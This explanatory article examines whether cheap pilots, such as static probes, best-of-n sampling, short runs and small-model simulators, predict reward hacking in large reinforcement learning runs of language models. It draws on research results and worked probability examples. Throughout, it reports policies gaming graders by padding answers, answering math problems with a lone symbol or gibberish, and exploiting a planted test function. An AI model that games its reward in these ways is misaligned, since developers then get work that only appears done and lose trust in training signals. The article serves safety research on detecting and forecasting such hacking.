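# Whether reward model exploits found in pilots predict hacks in full-scale reinforcement learning

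## What a pilot is and what it is asked to predict

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of most large language models. The model writes answers to prompts, an automatic grader scores each answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more common. The score only approximates what the developers want, so training can push the model toward answers that score well but do the job badly. This failure is called reward hacking.

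The training also takes a lot of compute. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) on a single run of a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used the same amount on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. Developers want to find flaws in the grader before such a run, so they first test it in ways that take little compute. A *pilot* is any such test, from a few hand-written bad answers to a small training run. The *full run* is the training run whose behavior the pilot should predict.

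### Policies, rewards and how training changes behavior

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. Each response sampled from it during training is called a *rollout*.

A *reward model* scores another model's responses. Developers usually train it on comparisons in which people picked the better of two answers, so its score estimates what people would pick. A *judge* is a language model instructed to accept or reject an answer, often with a reference solution to compare it against. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program such as a suite of software tests can also do the grading. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys all three and finds a weakness in each. Reward models reduce many human concerns to one number, judges' blind spots carry over into the reward,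 and programs check the result but not how the policy reached it. Researchers therefore distinguish the *proxy reward*, which is the score that training increases, from the *gold reward*, which is whatever an experiment treats as the truth, such as a hidden answer key.

Reward models have often given long answers higher scores because the people who supplied their training data tended to pick the longer answer. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found in 2024 that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that chat models got from training on human feedback. Padding an answer to raise its score is an *exploit*, a kind of response that earns high proxy reward without doing the intended task.

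Training can make a policy's answers longer without anyone instructing it to write more. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the basic update makes a response more likely if it scored above some baseline and less likely if it scored below. The amount by which a response beats the baseline is its *advantage*. If long answers beat the baseline on average, each update makes them slightly more common, so the next batch contains more of them to reward.

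Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates the baseline with an extra network, the value model, which predicts the remaining reward at each point in a response. PPO also stops adjusting a response's probability once that probability has moved past a set margin in the desired direction, to keep any single update from changing the policy too much.

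Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It draws a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another, giving response $i$ with reward $r_i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Suppose a judge accepts one response out of eight. That response gets an advantage of about 2.5, whereas if the judge accepts seven of the eight, each gets only about 0.35. An exploit that succeeds where honest attempts fail therefore gets a hard push.

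### The pilots, roughly in order of cost

The pilot that needs the least compute is a static probe, in which the developer writes bad answers, feeds them to the reward model or judge, and counts how many it accepts. For the length flaw, one would pad a hundred decent answers with repetition and see whether their scores rise. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 471 math problems to probe a range of judges with 13 kinds of junk answer, including lone symbols, gibberish and bare assertions that the answer is correct. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), audits took about 12 GPU-hours, while the main set of 36 training runs took about 175 on faster processors. Because a probe of the grader doesn't involve the policy, it can show that a judge accepts a lone "{" as the solution to a math problem, but not whether any policy would ever write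 one.

Best-of-n sampling uses the policy to draw n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. If the selected responses are much longer than the average response, the reward model has a length bias that the policy can already exploit. Lambert stresses that the procedure leaves the model unchanged, and this is its main limit as a pilot. Training reinforces a rewarded habit over thousands of updates, while best-of-n can only pick from what the starting policy already writes. Lambert also notes that PPO typically moves the distribution of responses much further from the starting one than best-of-n does, as measured by *KL distance*.

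A short run updates the policy and can use the same model as the full run, but it stops early, so it can miss hacking that starts late. In one run by Huang and colleagues, the judge's scores stayed close to those from GPT-4o, which served as a separate check, for about 450 training iterations. Then the judge's scores surged, and toward the end the GPT-4o scores fell steeply. A pilot that stopped at iteration 300 would have missed this divergence.

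Training a smaller policy for the full number of steps has the opposite gap. The steps are there and the capability isn't, so exploits that take some skill to find or carry out may never show up. (The cost ranking gets loose here, since a short run of a large model can easily cost more than a long run of a small one.)

The most elaborate pilot is a set of smaller reference runs used to fit a model of how hacking spreads. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) used ten runs of a policy with 0.6 billion parameters to forecast hacking in a policy with 4 billion. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and one run of the larger policy takes about 49. The method therefore uses more compute than it saves if the developer is checking a single planned run, but it starts to save compute at about three, because the same reference runs serve for every variant of the training setup that the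 developer wants to compare. The simulator sorts every rollout into correct, hacking or other, using a detector written in advance, so a new kind of exploit without a detector would be counted as "other" rather than as hacking.

Most of these pilots also leave out long tasks. Lyu and colleagues capped responses at 1,536 tokens, perhaps a thousand words, as did Deng and colleagues. That is enough for a short program but not for an exploit that takes fifty tool calls to set up.

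Small runs often predict the ordinary performance of large ones, which gives some reason to hope that they also predict hacks. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their large run and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the run followed the curve closely. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar extrapolation from models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to one of 72 billion. However, Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods that look better at small compute budgets turn out worse at large ones.

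Hacking looks harder to extrapolate than performance. An exploit may be absent from the pilot, which leaves no data to fit, whereas a performance curve has data from early on. And if the forecast is of proxy reward, successful hacking will look like better progress than expected.

### Four things one might predict

"Does the pilot predict hacking?" bundles together several questions, and a pilot can be good at one and useless at another.

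The broadest question is whether hacking will occur at all in the full run. A narrower one is which exploit the policy will use, which matters because a developer who has time to fix only three of twenty known flaws needs to know which three to fix. A third is when hacking will start, since hacking that would start at step 5,000 does no harm if the run ends at step 2,000. The starting point, or *onset*, depends on the definition. Deng and colleagues put it at the first step where at least half of the rollouts are hacks. Lyu and colleagues put it where the share of evaluation answers that successfully exploit the judge in one particular way is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two evaluations in a row. A run will usually reach the second threshold much sooner.

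The last thing a pilot is asked to predict is the amount of harm, meaning how much the hacking lowers gold reward. This depends partly on when training stops, because a policy often improves for a while before *overoptimization* sets in, the stage where proxy reward still rises but gold reward falls. Huang and colleagues' failed run ended in collapse, but its best checkpoint averaged 55.6 across math benchmarks, slightly above the 55.0 of a run graded by rules alone.

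In the length example, a static probe gives solid evidence about the flaw and a decent guess about which exploit to expect. It provides almost no information about timing, and it doesn't show whether the resulting answers will be mildly tedious or wrong.

### False alarms and misses

Compared with what later happens in training, a pilot can come out in four ways. The table fills them in for the length flaw.

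| | Policy exploits the flaw in the full run | Policy does not exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flaw shows up in the pilot** | Correct warning: padded answers score higher in the probe, and the policy would learn to pad | False alarm: padded answers score higher in the probe, but the policy never takes to padding |
| **Flaw does not show up in the pilot** | Miss: scores look fine in the pilot, and answers balloon late in the full run | Correct all-clear: length has no effect on the score, and answers stay a normal length |

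Huang and colleagues ran into both kinds of error. One of their judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. By any reasonable standard it failed the probes. Yet the policy trained with it showed no sign of hacking, which makes the probe result a false alarm, at least for that policy. (The researchers suspect that a stronger policy would have found the holes.)

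They then fine-tuned this judge to grade more accurately, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. This more accurate judge is the one that the policy hacked, mostly by answering with a single symbol or a long stretch of gibberish. The accuracy test, treated as a pilot, therefore failed to predict the hack. Probing would have exposed the weakness, but it would have flagged both judges to a similar degree, since the fine-tuned one accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time. Lyu and colleagues later distinguished the two much better by testing the exact strings that a policy might produce instead of averaging over a whole family of them.

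Acting on a false alarm can mean losing a real gain. The first judge failed the probes, but the policy trained with it scored 57.3 on the same benchmarks where training with rules alone gave 55.0. Fixing a reward model can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to a reward model and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO for 600 steps. The answers got shorter, but the policy also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Neither of these problems appeared in the runs without the penalty. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) subtracted a length term from the reward, and the policy quickly cut its answers short and did worse at the task at every penalty strength they compared.

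In the penalty case, a developer who retests the repaired reward model for length bias will find none and may conclude that the problem is solved. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the tester has access to the true reward. They recommend retesting with best-of-n or actual training, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length.

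Still, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some repair work or a usable grader. A miss can waste the full run, and it is easy to overlook because the reward keeps rising. Huang and colleagues caught the hacking in their run because they had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at every checkpoint. If nobody notices, the damaged model may be deployed, and Deng and colleagues cite evidence that hacking learned in training can carry over into harmful actions after deployment.

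If a repair takes 1,000 GPU-hours and reliably works, and a hacked run wastes 100,000, the repair is worth making whenever the chance of exploitation is above 1%. A pilot with many false alarms could therefore still be worth running. But these assumptions favor repair. Repairs can fail, as the length penalty did, and a developer who monitors the run can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose only part of it. Good monitoring therefore raises the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

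How far these results carry over to real training depends on the kind of reward the researchers used. Some experiments use learned reward models or judges, whose flaws arose by accident. This is more realistic, but nobody has a complete list of the flaws, and the gold reward is often only a better model. Other experiments use test suites with planted holes. For example, Deng and colleagues told the policy that a function called run_tests() would check its code, never showed it the function, and left it free to write its own version. Because the researchers know what to look for, they can count hacks almost exactly. But a planted hole can't show whether a pilot would have found one that nobody knew about, so each result should be reported with the kind of reward used.

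## What probability theory says a pilot can reveal

Some policy could hack almost any proxy reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that when the policy can be any distribution over actions, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. There are less trivial exceptions over a finite set of policies, and a pilot covers only a finite set. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy correctly ranks a robot that cleans the attic above one that cleans nothing, but wrongly ranks it above one that cleans both of the other rooms.

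A pilot that finds no exploit can put an upper limit on how common an exploit is in the starting policy, but it can't show that none exists. How useful that limit is depends on how much the full run can amplify rare behavior.

### How much each method amplifies a rare exploit

Suppose the starting policy produces a certain exploit with probability $p$. Best-of-n can return the exploit only if at least one of the $n$ samples contains it. The chance of that is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is never more than $np$, so best-of-64 can make an exploit at most 64 times as common. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of returning a response $y$, assuming no two responses get the same score:

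$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

Here $F(y)$ is the probability that a sample from the starting policy scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower. For the highest-scoring response, these are $1$ and $1-p$, which gives $1-(1-p)^n$ again, while lower-ranked responses gain less.

Let $p$ be 0.00001, or one response in 100,000, and suppose the proxy always scores the exploit highest. Best-of-64 then returns it in about 0.064% of outputs. A developer who reads 1,000 of those outputs has a slightly better than even chance of seeing no exploit.

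Reinforcement learning has no such cap. The usual objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL distance from the starting policy, where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting away. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability $\pi_0(y)$ by $e$ raised to the power of its reward divided by $\beta$, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the exploit's reward is $15\beta$ higher than every other response's, its multiplier is about 3.3 million times as large as theirs. The table shows how the probability of the one-in-100,000 exploit changes, assuming all other responses earn the same reward.

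| Reward advantage of the exploit | Share of outputs at the optimum | KL distance from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| $5\beta$ | 0.15% | 0.006 nats |
| $10\beta$ | 18% | 1.6 nats |
| $12\beta$ | 62% | 6.5 nats |
| $15\beta$ | 97% | 11 nats |

The exploit makes up half of all outputs when its advantage is about $\beta \log(1/p)$, which is $11.5\beta$ here. Best-of-n would need about 350,000 samples per prompt for the exploit to make up 97% of outputs.

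KL distance alone doesn't explain the contrast. Best-of-64 moves about 3.2 nats, but the second row of the table has an 18% exploit rate at 1.6 nats, half that distance. (The 3.2 figure comes from the standard formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which Beirami and colleagues show is an upper bound, though a close one when every individual response is improbable, as long texts are.) Nearly all of best-of-64's distance comes from choosing among ordinary answers, while the optimum's distance in this example comes only from making the exploit more likely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn against using KL distance to compare optimization methods for much the same reason.

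A run may stop well short of the optimum. But many runs, including most of those by Gao and colleagues, have no KL penalty. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, however rare they were at the start.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a judge only accepts or rejects, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. An exploit therefore doesn't become more common relative to honest answers that the judge also accepts. If honest answers pass 30% of the time on some prompt, the one-in-100,000 exploit can't rise above about 0.003% there, no matter how small $\beta$ gets. If honest answers never pass, the exploit can grow to nearly 100% of responses. This suggests piloting on prompts that the starting policy usually fails. It doesn't guarantee that easy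 prompts are safe, because the same network handles all prompts and behavior learned on hard ones may spread.

### What zero exploits in 10,000 samples rules out

Suppose a developer draws 10,000 samples from the starting policy and finds no exploits. If the true exploit rate were $u$, the chance of this would be $(1-u)^{10{,}000}$. That chance is 5% when $u \approx 0.0003$, so this is the 95% upper bound on the rate. A shortcut called the *rule of three* gives a bound of about $3/n$ when $n$ samples contain no exploits.

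A full run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 rollouts each draws just over a million responses. At a rate of 0.0003, about 300 of them would be exploits, even if training never made the exploit more common. The one-in-100,000 exploit has about a 90% chance of never appearing in the pilot, yet the full run would still draw it about ten times. For the bound to imply less than one expected appearance in the full run, the pilot would need roughly three times as many samples as the full run, which defeats the purpose of a small pilot.

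The bound also assumes independent samples from the prompts that the full run will use. Suppose the exploit works on only one prompt in 1,000, where the policy produces it 1% of the time. Its overall rate is again one in 100,000. If the pilot draws 100 samples from each of 100 prompts, it has about a 90% chance of including no vulnerable prompt, in which case more samples from the same prompts would not reveal the exploit. Spreading the same number of samples over more prompts would make finding it more likely. Someone also has to recognize the exploit when it appears.

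Even if an exploit appears only ten times in a million, its first appearance matters more under GRPO than its rarity suggests. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every response in a group fails, all the rewards equal the group mean and every advantage is zero. The prompt then contributes no reward signal, so nothing pushes the policy directly toward an exploit it hasn't sampled. But once the exploit appears among seven failures, it gets the large advantage of about 2.5 described earlier. Experiments are needed to determine whether a few such pushes start a takeoff, and what happens when the judge accepts the exploit only some of the time.

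Other algorithms do learn from groups in which every response fails. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group mean. Updates then shift probability from the sampled failures to other responses, including ones that no rollout has yet contained. In one experiment, they updated only on problems with no success in eight attempts. On both of the hard benchmarks they used, the trained model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the starting model did. A pilot could therefore miss an exploit just because it used a different algorithm from the full run.

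### Whether training creates behavior or reweights it

Sampling the starting policy is a good pilot to the extent that training makes existing behavior more common rather than creating new behavior. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that reinforcement learning works roughly this way. They compared models before and after training on math, code and visual problems, using *pass@k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and then passed them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. The starting model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions,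 although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

If exploits behave like solutions, the starting policy can already produce the full run's exploits, and a developer can list them in a pilot by drawing enough samples. Training would mainly determine which ones become common.

The best-known reply, *ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025), argues that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Its training method periodically resets the reference policy, so the KL penalty measures drift from a recent policy rather than the original one. By the formula above, if each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies probabilities by the exponential factor again, so three stages with an advantage of $5\beta$ have the same effect as one stage with $15\beta$. In the table, this raises the probability from 0.15% after one stage to 97% after three.

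Wu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on ProRL, later tested the ProRL models with 1,024 to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-coloring task, the first version raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but it and its starting model both reached 100% when given 2,048 attempts. Training therefore added some new solutions, mostly outside mathematics, but lost more than it added, and much of its effect was to make solutions the starting model could already produce more likely.

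Even those 48 questions don't settle the matter, because a language model normally gives every possible response some probability. Zero successes in 8,192 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 2,700. In these experiments, "new" behavior therefore means behavior too rare for the test to detect. The same definition applies to a pilot, because 10,000 samples can't distinguish an exploit with a probability of one in a million from one with a probability of zero.

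The question was still open in August 2026, according to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), and newer results support both answers. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model improved by 2.1 percentage points at one attempt per problem after 200 training steps, but its starting version solved more problems when each was given 64 attempts. Chen and colleagues argue that such declines don't prove that training adds nothing. They found that some problems the starting model had failed 256 times in a row became solvable early in training, while a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, which shows that a falling total can hide real gains. Their evidence comes from models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set, and a model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1% on it.

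The model's starting point also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning merely sharpened a model already trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but that reinforcement learning run directly on a pretraining checkpoint improved results at both one attempt and 32.

Looking at the parts of a response makes the two views easier to reconcile. According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), training rarely promotes tokens that the starting model found very unlikely, and mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible. But a long response depends on many choices. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If its success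 rate on each step rises to 70%, that probability rises to 17%. They tested this by training models only on single algebraic operations and then giving them chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least one in eight afterwards.

This may be the most worrying result in the dispute for pilots. Suppose the one-in-100,000 exploit takes five steps, the starting policy completes each step 10% of the time, and the same steps are useful for honest work. If ordinary training raises each step's success rate to 50%, the exploit's rate climbs to about 3%, even if the judge never rewarded the exploit itself. The rule-of-three bound was correct for the starting policy but is too low by a factor of about 100 for the later one.

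All of this evidence concerns correct solutions, so applying it to exploits requires a further inference. The reweighting view probably fits short, easy exploits best, such as answering with a lone symbol. For these, the starting rate should be informative, and the main danger is taking too few samples. For exploits that chain several skills, the starting rate could be badly misleading. Reweighting can also cause false alarms, because a policy that concentrates on some rewarded answers stops producing others, which may include an exploit found in the pilot.

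Fine-tuning on supervised examples can also introduce new behavior. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, which fell by 0.5 percentage points on average. When each of three training rounds also included fine-tuning on about 20 targeted examples and a matching choice of training problems, the share rose 9.8 points above that of the starting models. A developer who adds fine-tuning data after the pilot should therefore treat the pilot's result as out of date, even if the new data set is tiny.

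### Noise in the score and unfamiliar responses

So far the exploit has simply had a fixed probability and reward. Whether a pilot reveals it also depends on where its extra reward comes from. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two types in that taxonomy matter most here.

*Regressional Goodhart* is selection on noise. Suppose that the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among responses with proxy score $s$, the average true quality is

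$$E[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in proxy score is real and half is lucky error. Under these assumptions, more optimization still helps, and gold reward never falls as proxy reward rises.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimization moves responses out of the range where the reward model learned to score. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers without limit. Beyond some length, adding more stops improving the answer, and overoptimization sets in. Gao and colleagues expect this type to explain most of the decline in gold reward in their experiments, though they infer it from the shape of their fitted curves and didn't test it directly.

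A weak optimizer mostly reveals the first type. The $np$ bound applies to whole regions of responses as well as to single exploits. If one answer in 100,000 from the starting policy is longer than anything the reward model trained on, best-of-64 selects such an answer at most 0.064% of the time. It nearly always chooses between ordinary answers, where the reward model's errors are modest and look like noise. The pilot's gold reward then rises more slowly than its proxy reward, and a developer who extrapolates will expect smaller gains from the full run, but won't expect gold reward to fall.

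This reasoning assumes that the reward model was trained on responses like the starting policy's. If its training comparisons came from a different model, even a single sample may be unlike the responses in them, and a small pilot can run into extremal errors immediately. A pilot can also reach these errors with a large enough $n$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-n with an imperfect reward model suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large. The bound doesn't apply to static probes, because a developer can write a 10,000-word answer by hand no matter how rarely the policy would produce one. However, static probes only test for exploits the developer thinks of.

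## Best-of-n and reinforcement learning measured against a known true reward

The bounds in the last section limit how far each method can amplify an exploit, but they don't show how much quality falls in practice. Measuring that requires the true reward of a very large number of responses, and human ratings on that scale cost too much. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model's scores as the true reward. The models in their 2022 experiments were small and weak by current standards and are now mostly of historical interest, but later researchers keep reusing the setup and the curves.

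### The setup and the two curves

The gold reward was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Gao and colleagues scored pairs of responses with it and always labeled the higher-scoring response as the better one. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy, with best-of-n and with PPO, and recorded the gold reward during optimization. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion.

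Under both methods, gold reward rose at first and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. Two short formulas fit the averages well. With $d$ as the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and $R$ as the gain in gold reward over that policy, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly overoptimization later lowers it. Both must be fitted to data separately for each method and proxy.

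Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$.

For example, with the invented coefficients $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak for best-of-n is at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to an $n$ of about 147.

| n | KL distance (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
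|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

A developer who stops at best-of-64 sees only improvement. At best-of-1,000 the dip is small enough to mistake for noise, but by best-of-60,000 a third of the gain is gone.

For reinforcement learning, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, gold reward peaks at a gain of about 1.8 when $d$ is about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. It falls back to its starting level at about 148 nats.

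### Extrapolating within one method

The best evidence that these curves predict anything comes from best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula still fit the results, even though a lot can go wrong over that range.

The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. Gao and colleagues also fitted it to the early part of each run and extended it to the later part, but they had picked the formula after seeing complete runs. The formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so they doubt that it holds near the starting point, which is the only region a very short pilot covers. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse when they tried it.

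The location of the peak is also very sensitive to the coefficients, because $a/b$ is in an exponent. In the invented example, the right value of $b$ is 0.4, which puts the peak at 20 nats. If a developer's short run gives $b = 0.36$, the predicted peak moves to 35 nats, and if it gives 0.44, the predicted peak moves to 13. The same 10% errors would shift the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 4.9 or 3.3.

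The reinforcement learning curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer who stops at 13 nats loses about 2% of the best possible gain, and one who stops at 35 loses about 5%. A rough forecast may therefore be good enough if only average quality matters.

The curves can also be used to estimate roughly when the policy will reach the peak. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grows approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. If the policy in the example has moved 1 nat after 100 steps, it should reach the 20-nat peak around step 450. This estimate combines two of their findings in a way they didn't test, and it assumes constant training settings.

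Pilots can also save compute by using small reward models, because the coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed and $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a developer could fit the trend on small reward models and estimate the peak for a larger one. The amount of training data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

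Proxy reward was harder to forecast than gold reward. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for it, and their extrapolations were too low at large KL distances. Because proxy reward routinely exceeded the forecast in these experiments, a developer can't treat that result as a clear sign of hacking.

### Why a best-of-n peak doesn't give the stopping point for training

A developer can't reliably stop the training run at the KL distance where the true reward peaks under best-of-n, because reinforcement learning covers far more KL distance than best-of-n, both for the same improvement and for the same amount of overoptimization. In the invented example, stopping the training run at the best-of-n peak of 4 nats would miss about a fifth of the available gain. Extending best-of-n to the distances reinforcement learning covers is impractical, since it would need about 1.4 billion samples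 per prompt to reach 20 nats.

The last section showed that a targeted change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL distance. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can also change in ways that add KL distance but improve neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. Reinforcement learning can accumulate many such changes, while best-of-n stays close to the starting policy.

The measurements may not be comparable either. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) calculated the distance for best-of-n with the standard formula, but estimated it for PPO as half the average squared log ratio between the new and old probabilities. That estimate is accurate only while the two policies are close. Their best-of-n experiments went up to 8.4 nats and their PPO plots to 150 nats, but some of that difference may come from the estimator.

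Proxy reward works better as a common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike. A developer could therefore plot the curve for best-of-n and use it to estimate a training run's gold reward from its proxy reward. But the curves matched only approximately. Reinforcement learning needed more proxy reward early on to reach the same gold reward, and it later peaked at a higher gold reward than best-of-n did. The best-of-n curve would therefore overestimate the run's gold reward at first and underestimate it later.

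Another option is to count samples. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measures how many images an untrained image generator must draw before the best one is as likely to be correct as a single image from a version trained with reinforcement learning. With a perfect picker, the number was about 7.5 on average over 398 prompts. About 4 images were enough for prompts that didn't ask for objects in particular positions, but even 32 weren't enough for prompts that did. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the untrained one had failed 128 times in a row, and 1,024 attempts by the untrained model solved only half of these. These results concern correct images rather than exploits, and a different kind of model, but they suggest that no single number of samples is equivalent to training, even within one run.

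A pilot that compares reward models using best-of-n may also pick the wrong one for the full run. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas training updates also depend on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning.

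### Does the size of the policy matter?

Gao and colleagues compared 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter policies against the same proxy. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. They had expected something closer to earlier overoptimization in the larger policy, which would have made a small policy a poor pilot. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better.

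For a developer, this is about the most convenient result in the paper. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) cites it to help justify using a policy with only 410 million parameters.

This result rests on only two policies, which differ in size by a factor of five, so the evidence is limited. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation. They also warn that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, so the curves might not hold for models that are. Later experiments have also found exploits that appear only above some level of capability. The result is probably best read as covering the overoptimization seen in these policies, which drifted into responses that the reward model overrates, and not exploits that take skill.

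### The same reward models under both methods

Coste and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a best-of-n pilot leads to the right conclusion about a reward model. They rebuilt Gao and colleagues' setup with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and found the same general pattern. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

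They mainly studied ensembles, which score each response with several reward models. They trained five copies that differed only in random seed and combined the scores in three ways. The first takes the average. The second takes the lowest score, so an exploit works only if every copy scores it highly. The third takes the average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement among the copies.

With best-of-n, the two cautious versions showed no overoptimization at all, even at $n = 12{,}500$. With PPO and no KL penalty, the same ensembles did overoptimize, though less than single reward models did. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without a notable loss of performance. (A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and that did hurt performance.)

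So a developer who had approved one of these ensembles based on its best-of-12,500 results would have been wrong about an unpenalized training run. The pilot was already large, taking about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Without the flipped labels, Coste and colleagues had difficulty observing overoptimization with best-of-n even for single reward models.

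Best-of-n led to overoptimization on some of the five copies of the reward model but not on others, even though all five had the same training data and settings. The result of a pilot on one copy therefore may not hold for another, and a developer who retrains the reward model after the pilot should run the pilot again.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar divergence with reward models trained on human comparisons, so the flaws didn't come from a synthetic gold model. The study used best-of-n with up to 64 samples for summaries and up to 32 for chat, and scored the results with a reward model larger than any it optimized against. By that measure, summaries picked by a typical single reward model of the largest size optimized against beat the starting policy's about 85% of the time. KL distances were much higher with PPO, and in many runs the larger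 model's scores fell while the training objective improved. Ensembles made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

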